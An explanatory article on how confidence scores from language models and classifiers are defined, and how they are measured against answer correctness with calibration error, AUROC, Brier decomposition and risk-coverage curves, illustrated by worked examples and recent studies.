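# Model confidence as a signal of answer correctness

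## What is meant by a model's confidence

In machine learning, a confidence score is any number attached to a model's answer and read as a sign that the answer is right. Models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a score that tracks correctness lets a user check the doubtful answers, or lets a program withhold them. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) alone compares 27 methods of computing such a score. Ten use the probabilities of words, thirteen use the consistency of repeated answers, and four use the model's own rating of how sure it is. Researchers use the word "confidence" for all these different measurements, and for another, older one that they compute while a model is still in training.

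### Basic vocabulary

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, but softmax does not guarantee that classes given 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

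A language model works like a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. At each step it gives every token a probability, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

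Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then tune them in post-training to follow instructions and give useful answers. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

### One question, several numbers

Suppose a user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model correctly answers "1869". Its confidence in that answer can be measured in four ways, shown here with invented figures. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives a token probability of 0.62. Asking the question ten times yields 1869 eight times, a sampled agreement of 0.80. When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "95%", which is its stated confidence. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the intermediate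 numbers it computes on the way to an output), gives a 0.71 chance that the answer is right.

These numbers differ partly because the 0.62 applies to one exact wording, while the count of eight also includes "It opened in 1869". But no general rule converts one of them into another, and they can be nearly unrelated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a probe on five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), using factual questions and mathematics problems. Stated confidence had a pooled rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most settings, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether the samples would disagree, so some agreement was to be expected,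 and the probe's output predicted correctness only indirectly.

Even a single measure of confidence can give different values for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability, adjusted for answer length, was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

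The older use of "confidence" comes from training classifiers. For example, a photograph might have the gold label "wolf", meaning that the dataset records "wolf" as the correct answer. Over five epochs, an image classifier gives "wolf" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 (again invented). Their mean, 0.60, is the gold-label confidence. If the classifier's top label was "husky" at the first epoch and "wolf" at the other four, its epoch-wise agreement is four out of five, or 0.80. If the annotator had entered "husky" instead and the classifier's outputs were the same, the agreement would still be 0.80, but the gold-label confidence would be at most 0.40, because the probabilities of the two classes can't add up to more than 1.

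Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) popularized the name "confidence" for this mean in *Dataset Cartography*. They used it with text classifiers rather than image classifiers, to sort training examples into easy, ambiguous and hard ones. A footnote distinguishes it from the probability of the model's own top label, and the two are easy to confuse when the term is used without its definition.

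| Quantity | What one observes | Does computing it take the gold label? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-label confidence | Probability of the gold label at each epoch | Yes | A training example |
| Epoch-wise agreement | Top labels at different epochs | No | One input, usually a training example |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens in an answer | No | One particular answer, in one wording |
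| Sampled agreement | Repeated answers to one question | No | The answer whose matches one counts |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the model's output | No | One answer, or the question if the model states it before answering |
| Probe output | Internal activations | Not in use, though training a probe for correctness takes labelled answers | The question before the model answers; the answer too, afterwards |

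Where a quantity is useful depends on its entry in the third column. Gold-label confidence can help to clean a dataset, but it cannot help a user decide whether to trust the answer to a new question, because nobody has the gold label for that question.

The moment of reading, shown in the last column, affects how well confidence predicts correctness. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to manage language models on local hardware, found that a probe read after the answer predicts correctness better than one read before it, when the activations reflect only the question. Much of the early signal can come from the question's wording. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a separate classifier given only the question text reached an AUROC of 0.74, but on the medical questions of MedQA the same approach reached only 0.53. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong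 one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Producing an answer and believing it

These numbers are not necessarily all estimates of the model's belief that its answer is true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) distinguishes a model's belief, defined as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, from the distribution of answers the model generates. Uncertainty in the belief comes from not knowing the facts, while randomness in the answers comes from sampling. Agreement among sampled answers estimates the belief only if the two distributions coincide, which researchers who use repeated answers usually assume without saying so. Matta and colleagues use the belief as a standard for testing the scores, without claiming that models hold coherent beliefs.

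We should expect the two distributions to differ when training rewards a model for giving its best guess. Suppose that, on the model's evidence, 1869 has a 0.6 probability of being the correct answer. The model should then answer 1869 every time. Ten samples will all agree and the token probability will be close to 1, but the chance of being right is still 0.6. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more generally that, under an objective that rewards the best response, generation probabilities will be systematically higher than the probability that the response is correct.

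A classifier's probabilities can also be read in two ways. If four in ten annotators call a comment offensive, an output of 0.4 for "offensive" may accurately reflect the split in opinion. The same 0.4 can instead be read as the chance that the label "offensive" is correct. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out that a uniform output is therefore ambiguous, because it may mean that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction should not be trusted.

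*Generating with Confidence* (2023) distinguishes confidence from uncertainty, which many papers treat as its opposite. Uncertainty depends only on the question and measures how widely the model's possible answers vary, while confidence depends on both the question and one particular answer. In an example from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), the question asks for the capital of France. Uncertainty covers all the possible answers, including Paris, Toulouse and Lyon, while confidence can be the probability of "Paris". In the experiments in *Generating with Confidence*, confidence was a more reliable indicator than uncertainty of whether a given response was correct.

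### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers traditionally split uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more data or a better model could remove, and an aleatoric part, which remains because the data are noisy or incomplete. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, show that the two parts have no agreed definition. This makes it hard to define confidence as a low level of either part.

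In their example, a learner making a yes-or-no prediction has ruled out all but two possibilities after training, that "yes" is certain or that "yes" is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining models must call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of remaining models must call it close to zero. Others define it as distance from the training data, so they can't assess it in this example without knowing where the data were. Irreducible uncertainty also depends on which models are allowed. If a straight line is fitted to curved data, some error will remain however much data is collected. That error is irreducible only if the model must be a straight line, since fitting a curve would remove it.

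In practice, estimates of the uncertainty due to missing knowledge and the uncertainty due to a noisy world are hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimators of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Even a clean separation would not settle what "confidence" means, because an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has that chance whichever source the doubt comes from. The distinction matters for deciding what to do next, such as whether to look something up.

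### Right about what?

A confidence score can be used to predict whether a particular answer is right, whether the majority answer is right, or whether the model usually gets the question right. The same score can be a good sign of one of these and a poor sign of another. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 15, and a model that attempts it ten times answers 15 four times and 12 six times. A user who receives one of the 15s has a correct answer, but a system that takes a majority vote returns 12. The model's success rate is 0.4, so it usually gets the problem wrong.

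*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalises the difference between judging one answer and judging the model's ability on a question. The two are equivalent for a classifier that always returns the same label for a given input, so older work had no need to separate them, but they differ by an exact amount for a model that samples its answers. Let μ be the model's success rate on a question, and let the error of a confidence be its squared distance from the target (averaged over questions, this is the Brier score). On the problem above, where μ = 0.4, a confidence of 0.4 has no error against the success rate. Against single answers marked 0 or 1, its average error is μ(1 − μ), here 0.24, and no other fixed confidence for that question has a lower average error.

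Whether confidence refers to a single answer or to the model's success rate on a problem has practical effects. Yang and colleagues tried to predict, for each of 500 mathematics problems, whether at least one of several attempts would succeed. One predictor used the true correctness of a single sampled answer. For Qwen3-8B, its mean squared error grew from 0.054 at one attempt to 0.154 at 64. A probe trained on success rates, without access to the true correctness, had an error of 0.013 at 64 attempts.

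Some training methods now use different targets for a model's confidence depending on where in the response it is stated. *CALIBER* (2026) has a model state one confidence before it reasons, trained towards its success rate on the question, and another after it answers, trained towards whether that answer was correct. When a system votes among several answers, confidence can instead refer to the majority answer. In one experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the most common answer is graded, and its confidence is the average of the confidences stated in the runs that reached it.

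A score that tracks only how hard a question is can seem to predict correctness well on a test of mixed difficulty, because most of the right answers are to easy questions. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the model's reasoning added little predictive value across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

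### Where the correctness label comes from

Testing whether confidence predicts correctness requires a correctness label for each answer, which is 1 if the answer was judged correct and 0 if not. The label and the confidence score must refer to the same answer, which Kim and Kang call the alignment rule.

The simplest way to label an answer as correct is to require an exact match with the reference answer, but this rejects "November 1869" when the reference is "1869". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, including "not 1869". Other rules accept an answer if its word overlap with the reference reaches a threshold. For code, a test suite runs the program and accepts it if the tests pass, so the label is only as reliable as the tests. A judge model, which is a second language model that compares the answer with the reference, can handle paraphrases but also makes mistakes.

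Human judgement is the usual standard for whether an answer is correct, but it is rarely used. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 of them (91 per cent) used an automated judge to decide correctness. Of those 61, 14 had checked the judge against human judgements.

Grading errors of this kind are common enough to change whether a model looks overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Exact-match grading gave accuracies of 0.86 and 0.88, respectively. A hand audit found that exact match had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. Accepting these answers and dropping one disputed question raised the accuracies to 0.909 and 0.919. A model with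 an average confidence of 0.90 would look overconfident on the original labels but slightly underconfident on the audited ones.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends tasks such as code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer without a similarity threshold. This removes the threshold as a source of error, but the program can still misgrade answers. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automated grades by hand and found five mistakes, all from the grader for symbolic mathematics, which had rejected correct answers because of their formatting.

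Random errors in the labels pull every AUROC towards 0.5, the score for random guessing. Ielanskyi and colleagues give the formula *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p* for what an AUROC of *A* becomes when each label flips with probability *p*. Better scores lose more. With one label in ten flipped, 0.90 falls to 0.82 and 0.60 falls to 0.58. The formula holds when half of the answers are right. If nine in ten are right, the same error rate lowers 0.90 to about 0.70, because half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

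Random marking errors preserve the order of the scores on a large enough test, but errors that correlate with the score do not. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) traces one such correlation to the length of the response. A long answer has a low product of token probabilities, and a rule based on word overlap tends to mark it wrong even when it contains the right fact. The test then counts the low token score as having predicted a mistake, even though the answer was correct.

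The choice of correctness rule can decide which confidence method ranks highest. When Ielanskyi and colleagues judged each method by the rule that favoured it most, a score based on the least probable token reached the top three in 50 per cent of cases, up from 12.5 per cent under an average of judge models. Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores on answers that people had graded, from four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In nine of twelve pairings of model and dataset, the score that was best by human labels had an average rank of 4.4 or worse under the poorest judges, but between 1.0 and 2.3 under good judges. Averaging over four judge models roughly halves the spread of the estimates, by Ielanskyi and colleagues' rule of thumb, but it cannot remove a mistake that all four judges share.

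## How confidence is scored against correctness

The test data pair the confidence in each answer with a label of correct or incorrect. Researchers usually want to know whether the confidences match how often the answers are correct (calibration) and whether correct answers get higher confidences than incorrect ones (discrimination). A signal can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Signal B gives 0.95 to six answers, five of which are right, and 0.55 to the other four, one of which is right.

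### Calibration

A signal is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the answers with confidence *p* are right:

P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Signal A is calibrated, because 60 per cent of the answers at 0.6 are right. Signal B is overconfident at both of its values, because only 83 per cent of the answers at 0.95 and 25 per cent of those at 0.55 are right.

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated signal has all its points on the diagonal. Both of B's points, (0.95, 0.83) and (0.55, 0.25), lie below it.

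The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to its size. If bin *k* holds nₖ of the N answers, with mean confidence cₖ and a share aₖ right, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

For B this gives 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.55| = 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19. For A it gives 0. Some researchers use the root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE), which gives large gaps more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging and then taking the square root.

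### Discrimination

A has the better ECE, but B is more useful to someone who has time to check only four of the ten answers by hand. With B, they would check the four answers at 0.55, three of which are wrong. A gives no reason to check one answer rather than another, and four answers picked at random would contain 1.6 errors on average.

AUROC measures this ability. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. One can compute the same area by counting pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With R right answers and F wrong ones, let W be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and T the number of ties:

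AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × F)

The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under B, the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in 15 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Under A, all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A signal that gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.4.

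### The Brier score and its three parts

Written out for confidences cᵢ and labels yᵢ, the Brier score (lower is better) is

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Signal A scores 0.24 and signal B scores 0.2025. B comes out ahead even though it is worse calibrated.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. If an answer has a true chance μ of being right, reporting a confidence c adds (c − μ)² to the unavoidable error of μ(1 − μ), so the best report is c = μ. Developers also use proper scoring rules as rewards in training. ECE is not proper. A forecaster who knew that six of ten answers each had a 0.83 chance of being right and the other four each had a 0.25 chance could report 0.6 for all ten and still have an ECE of 0.

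The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and weather forecasters worked out long ago how to separate them. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Grouping together the answers that have the same confidence, and writing *a* for the overall share of right answers, we get

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

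Reliability, the first sum, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution, the second sum, measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy. It is large when the signal sorts answers into groups that really differ, and it lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how many answers are right, and no signal can change it. For B:

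- Reliability: 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.833)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.25)² = 0.0442
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.6)² = 0.0817
- Uncertainty: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The total is 0.0442 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.2025, as before. For A, reliability and resolution are both 0, so only the uncertainty remains. The three terms add up exactly only when all the answers in each bin share one confidence value.

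Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical methods can always correct reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. Changing B's 0.95 to 0.83 and its 0.55 to 0.25 lowers its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.158. B is preferable mainly because the same correction cannot improve A, which is already calibrated and gives every answer the same confidence.

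### Risk and coverage

Many systems use confidence to decide which answers to give and which to withhold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. For a threshold *t*,

coverage(*t*) = (answers with confidence ≥ *t*) / N

risk(*t*) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ *t*) / (answers with confidence ≥ *t*)

Lowering the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better. Signal B gives two points, a risk of 0.167 at a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0.4 at full coverage. No threshold on B lets a system answer just 80 per cent of the questions, so a system that must answer that many has to answer them all, at a risk of 0.4. The area for B is therefore 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26. With signal A, the system can only answer every question, so the area is 0.40.

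| Measure | Signal A | Signal B | B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.2025 | 0.158 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.0442 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0.0817 | 0.0817 |

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that real models can also be well calibrated on MMLU-Pro exam questions without reliably giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

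### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose that, on the same ten answers, another signal gives 0.68 to five answers, two of them right, and 0.62 to the other five, four of them right. The signal gives higher confidence to the less accurate group. Ten bins of equal width put all the answers between 0.6 and 0.7, where the mean confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is only 0.05. Twenty bins of equal width separate the two groups, and the ECE rises to 0.23.

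Some researchers instead use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. This avoids empty bins, but if half of the confidences are exactly 0.95, the program has to split identical values between bins arbitrarily. Because researchers bin answers differently, "ECE" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

Finer bins hold fewer answers each, so chance has a larger effect on the accuracy measured in each bin. Even if a signal is perfectly calibrated, a bin of 20 answers at confidence 0.8 will have an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy by chance. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.007. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A small test therefore makes a well-calibrated signal look miscalibrated, and two ECEs are comparable only if the samples and bins are similar.

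Small samples distort Murphy's split too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split computed from a sample gives an overly optimistic estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. In the extreme case, where all ten answers have different confidences, each group holds one answer, its accuracy is 0 or 1, and the resolution is 0.24, the maximum. Recalibration could then bring the Brier score down to 0, but only by setting each confidence to match the answer's known label. The corrected version of B has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its values of 0.83 and 0.25 come from the same answers used to score it. Fitting the correction on one set of answers and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

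AUROC doesn't use bins, but it is also unstable on small tests. If the grader was mistaken about the one answer at 0.95 that B was marked wrong on, correcting that label would raise B's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.93. One label hardly matters on a test of thousands of answers, but *Efficient Confidence Evaluation in NLG with Gold-Standard Correctness Labels* (2025) warns that label errors are a particular problem when competing methods have similar scores.

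### Pooled datasets and missing answers

Researchers often combine several datasets into one test, which can raise a signal's AUROC even if the signal only separates one dataset from another. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of an easy dataset right and 30 per cent of an equally large hard one. A signal that gives 0.9 to every question in the easy dataset and 0.3 to every question in the hard one has an AUROC of 0.5 on each, because all the answers within a dataset get the same score. On the combined data, its AUROC is 0.81.

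The same thing happens among questions of varying difficulty within one dataset. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a difficulty drawn between 0 and 1, and each answer was right with probability one minus that difficulty. A signal based only on the difficulty had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would make it a good confidence score by the usual standards. Even a signal randomly set to 0 or 1, with probabilities determined by the difficulty, reached an AUROC of 0.67.

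Pooling can also hide miscalibration. The pooled accuracy on the two datasets above is 0.6, so a signal that gives every answer 0.6 has a pooled ECE of 0, even though its ECE on each dataset alone is 0.3. More generally, Matta and colleagues show that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the signal. Their proof uses the subset of answers that the model got wrong, where any confidence above zero is an error. Nobody can pick out that subset in advance, but the argument applies equally to subsets by topic or difficulty, which users do encounter. For example, a model calibrated on a mixed benchmark may be overconfident on legal questions.

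The Brier score is also hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the model's accuracy, a. A constant signal equal to a scores 0.24 when the model gets 60 per cent right but only 0.0475 when it gets 95 per cent right. Weather forecasters deal with this by reporting the relative improvement over the constant forecast, 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a)). For signal B this is 0.16.

Comparisons between signals are also unfair when each signal is scored on different answers. Matta and colleagues dropped refusals and cut-off outputs when measuring sampled agreement. They also dropped stated confidences that their program could not parse, and answers to a true-or-false check if neither "True" nor "False" was among the model's most probable tokens. Such rules are common and often unavoidable, but the missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample. If signal B had no value for the one wrong answer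 at 0.95, its AUROC would be 0.92 instead of 0.79. A fair comparison scores all signals on only the answers for which every signal has a value, and includes the number of answers left out.

### When a model uses only a few values

Stated confidences tend to fall on a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Findings of ACL, 2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight different values in total, and it stated a confidence of exactly 95 for more than half of the sentences.

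When a confidence score takes only a few values, users have few thresholds to choose from. A user could reach an accuracy of 97.9 per cent by rejecting the 23.6 per cent of sentences with the lowest confidence and keeping the rest. To reach 98 per cent, the user had to move to the next available value and reject 39.7 per cent.

When confidence scores take few distinct values, the area under a curve also depends on how one joins the points. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, where the risk-coverage curve plots risk against the share answered. A larger area is better, and accuracy is set to 1 by convention when the system rejects everything. One can join neighbouring points with straight lines or with steps that hold accuracy at its old value until the next threshold. Straight lines imply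 that accuracy improves gradually between neighbouring points, even though no threshold exists there.

The ten answers show how much this matters. With steps, the areas are 0.60 for signal A and 0.74 for signal B. With straight lines, A's only real point (nothing rejected, accuracy 0.6) is joined to the conventional end point, and its area rises to 0.80, close to B's 0.84. The constant signal gets most of the credit of an informative one. (A program could instead reject a random part of a tied group, which would leave A at 0.60 and give B about 0.78.)

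Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five signals on four text-classification datasets, which covered the sentiment of film reviews on two scales, the topic of questions and the relevance of products to a search. The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the datasets, were as follows:

| Signal | Area with straight lines (rank) | Area with steps (rank) | Answers on the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
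| Sampled agreement, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Stated confidence, asking for two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Mean stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, switching from straight lines to steps lowered the score for sampled agreement from 0.814 to 0.703 and moved it from first to last of four. The score for token probability did not change, because its values are so finely spread that lines and steps coincide. Random confidences scored 0.652 on Qwen3-32B, which should be close to the model's accuracy. By the arithmetic used for signal A, a constant confidence would then score about 0.83 with straight lines, more than any of the five signals, so straight lines are hard to defend for such data.

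Sampled agreement may have come last partly because the experiment used only four samples, which allow at most four values of agreement. But its AUROC, 0.573, was also the lowest of the five, so the small number of values does not fully explain the poor result. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight lines in the published code of several earlier papers, including *Generating with Confidence*. The straight lines have little effect on continuous scores, so those papers' results are not necessarily wrong.

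They also propose a way to get more values out of a stated confidence. When the model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have stood in each place, and one can average over them:

confidence in per cent = Σ_d 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ_d *d* × P(units digit = *d*)

If the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit was certainly 5, the result is 93. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews, the method produced 630 different values, and the user could reach 98 per cent accuracy by rejecting 28.1 per cent of the sentences instead of 39.7 per cent. The average area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as for the mean of four stated confidences, with a quarter of the computation. ECE hardly changed (0.235 before, 0.234 after), so the finer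 scale helps with thresholds but does not reduce the model's overconfidence. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

Since a signal can score well without looking at the answer, Xia and colleagues propose three further measures, none of which needs correctness labels:

- Robustness: the confidence should stay the same if the prompt is reworded and the answer keeps its meaning. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across prompts, averaged over questions.
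- Stability: the confidence should stay the same for differently worded answers with the same meaning. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation within the largest group of equivalent answers.
- Sensitivity: the confidence should change when the meaning changes. The score takes the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, and compares it with the average difference within the largest group.

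In symbols, if Δ(G, H) is the mean of |c(y) − c(y′)| over all pairs with y in group G and y′ in group H, sensitivity is the average over questions of

|Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|

Xia and colleagues tested ten signals on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters up to Mistral Large (123 billion) and GPT-4o. To measure robustness, they used ten wordings of the instruction, and for the other two measures they sampled ten answers per question. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct and which had the same meaning. In a check of 200 items, its correctness judgements matched those of two human annotators in 95 per cent of the cases where the annotators agreed. The study left out sampled agreement because the measures rely on repeated answers.

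These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, averaged over models:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
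| Probe on the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The probe that reads only the question is a real example of the simulated difficulty signal. It is fairly well calibrated and ranks answers well across questions, but it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence. It also had the best average rank over all the measures and datasets. This is a reason to distrust such averages, because a signal that ignores the answer is automatically perfectly stable.

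The high robustness and stability scores are less impressive than they look, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, which makes 0.5 the lowest possible score. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model received that score on a question about the element with the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers to all ten prompts but stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five. The wording of the request for a confidence matters more than the wording of the request for an answer. Varying the wording of the confidence request lowered the average robustness of stated confidence from 0.986 to 0.913.

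Sensitivity has a more serious weakness, because it measures whether the confidence changed but not whether it moved in the right direction. Xia and colleagues give the example of a question about which lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stated a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 in the correct answers, "Concave" and "Concave lens", yet it scored a perfect 1 on both stability and sensitivity.

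Xia and colleagues partly address this by checking whether sensitivity is higher when the two groups of answers differ in correctness. Sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347 for the probability of "True", from 0.170 to 0.270 for the probe on the answer, and only from 0.084 to 0.089 for stated confidence. This supports the measure for some signals, but where labels are available, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would test it directly. Across all the results, sensitivity had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with AUROC, so the two measure different things.

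### Confidence as a coherent set of probabilities

Matta and colleagues ask for more than a good match with correctness. If a confidence is a probability, then the confidences a model gives to related questions should obey the rules of probability. Their set of tests, called C1, has three parts. Usefulness covers calibration and discrimination. Faithfulness requires that rewording a question or an answer leaves the confidence unchanged, much like Xia and colleagues' robustness and stability. Structural coherence, the new part, has three requirements:

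- Normalization: the confidences in all the different answers to one question should add up to 1.
- Conjunction: confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first.
- Entailment: confidence in a two-step question should not exceed confidence in its second step once the model has been told the answer to the first.

In their main experiment, Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. They measured normalization, calibration and discrimination on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and the other two structural requirements on two-step questions from MuSiQue. They compared stated confidence, the probability of "True" in a true-or-false check, and agreement among sampled answers.

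| Measure | Stated confidence | Probability of "True" | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSCE, 20 bins | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the sum of confidences from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average deviation from the conjunction rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

A distance of 5 from normalization means the confidences add up to about 6. This happens, for instance, when a model gives six different answers to the same question over repeated runs and is nearly certain of each. At most one of them can be right, so the confidences can't all be probabilities. Sampled agreement always has a distance of 0, because the shares of the 16 sampled answers add up to 1.

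A low deviation is not always a good sign. Stated confidence nearly satisfies the conjunction rule because almost all its values are close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. It also breaks the entailment rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions, compared with 31 per cent for sampled agreement. Matta and colleagues take the 31 per cent as evidence that the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent, which stated confidence hides because it is almost always near 1.

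That conclusion is too strong. Suppose someone is nearly sure that a chemist was born in France. Asked for the capital of the chemist's country of birth, they confidently answer "Paris". After learning that the chemist was born in Kazakhstan, they hesitate between Astana and Almaty. Their confidence has fallen although the question has become easier, which is coherent because the new information contradicted what they believed. It would still count as a violation under the entailment test, and the conjunction test has the same problem. Some of the 31 per cent may also come from chance variation among 16 samples. Matta and colleagues argue against this by showing that violations grow with more samples, but their evidence comes from the rewording test rather than the entailment test.

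Neither the normalization results nor the criticism of calibration as the only criterion depends on this argument. In a smaller run on other models, Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000. The model answered no questions correctly, and its normalization score implies that it stated a probability of 0 every time.

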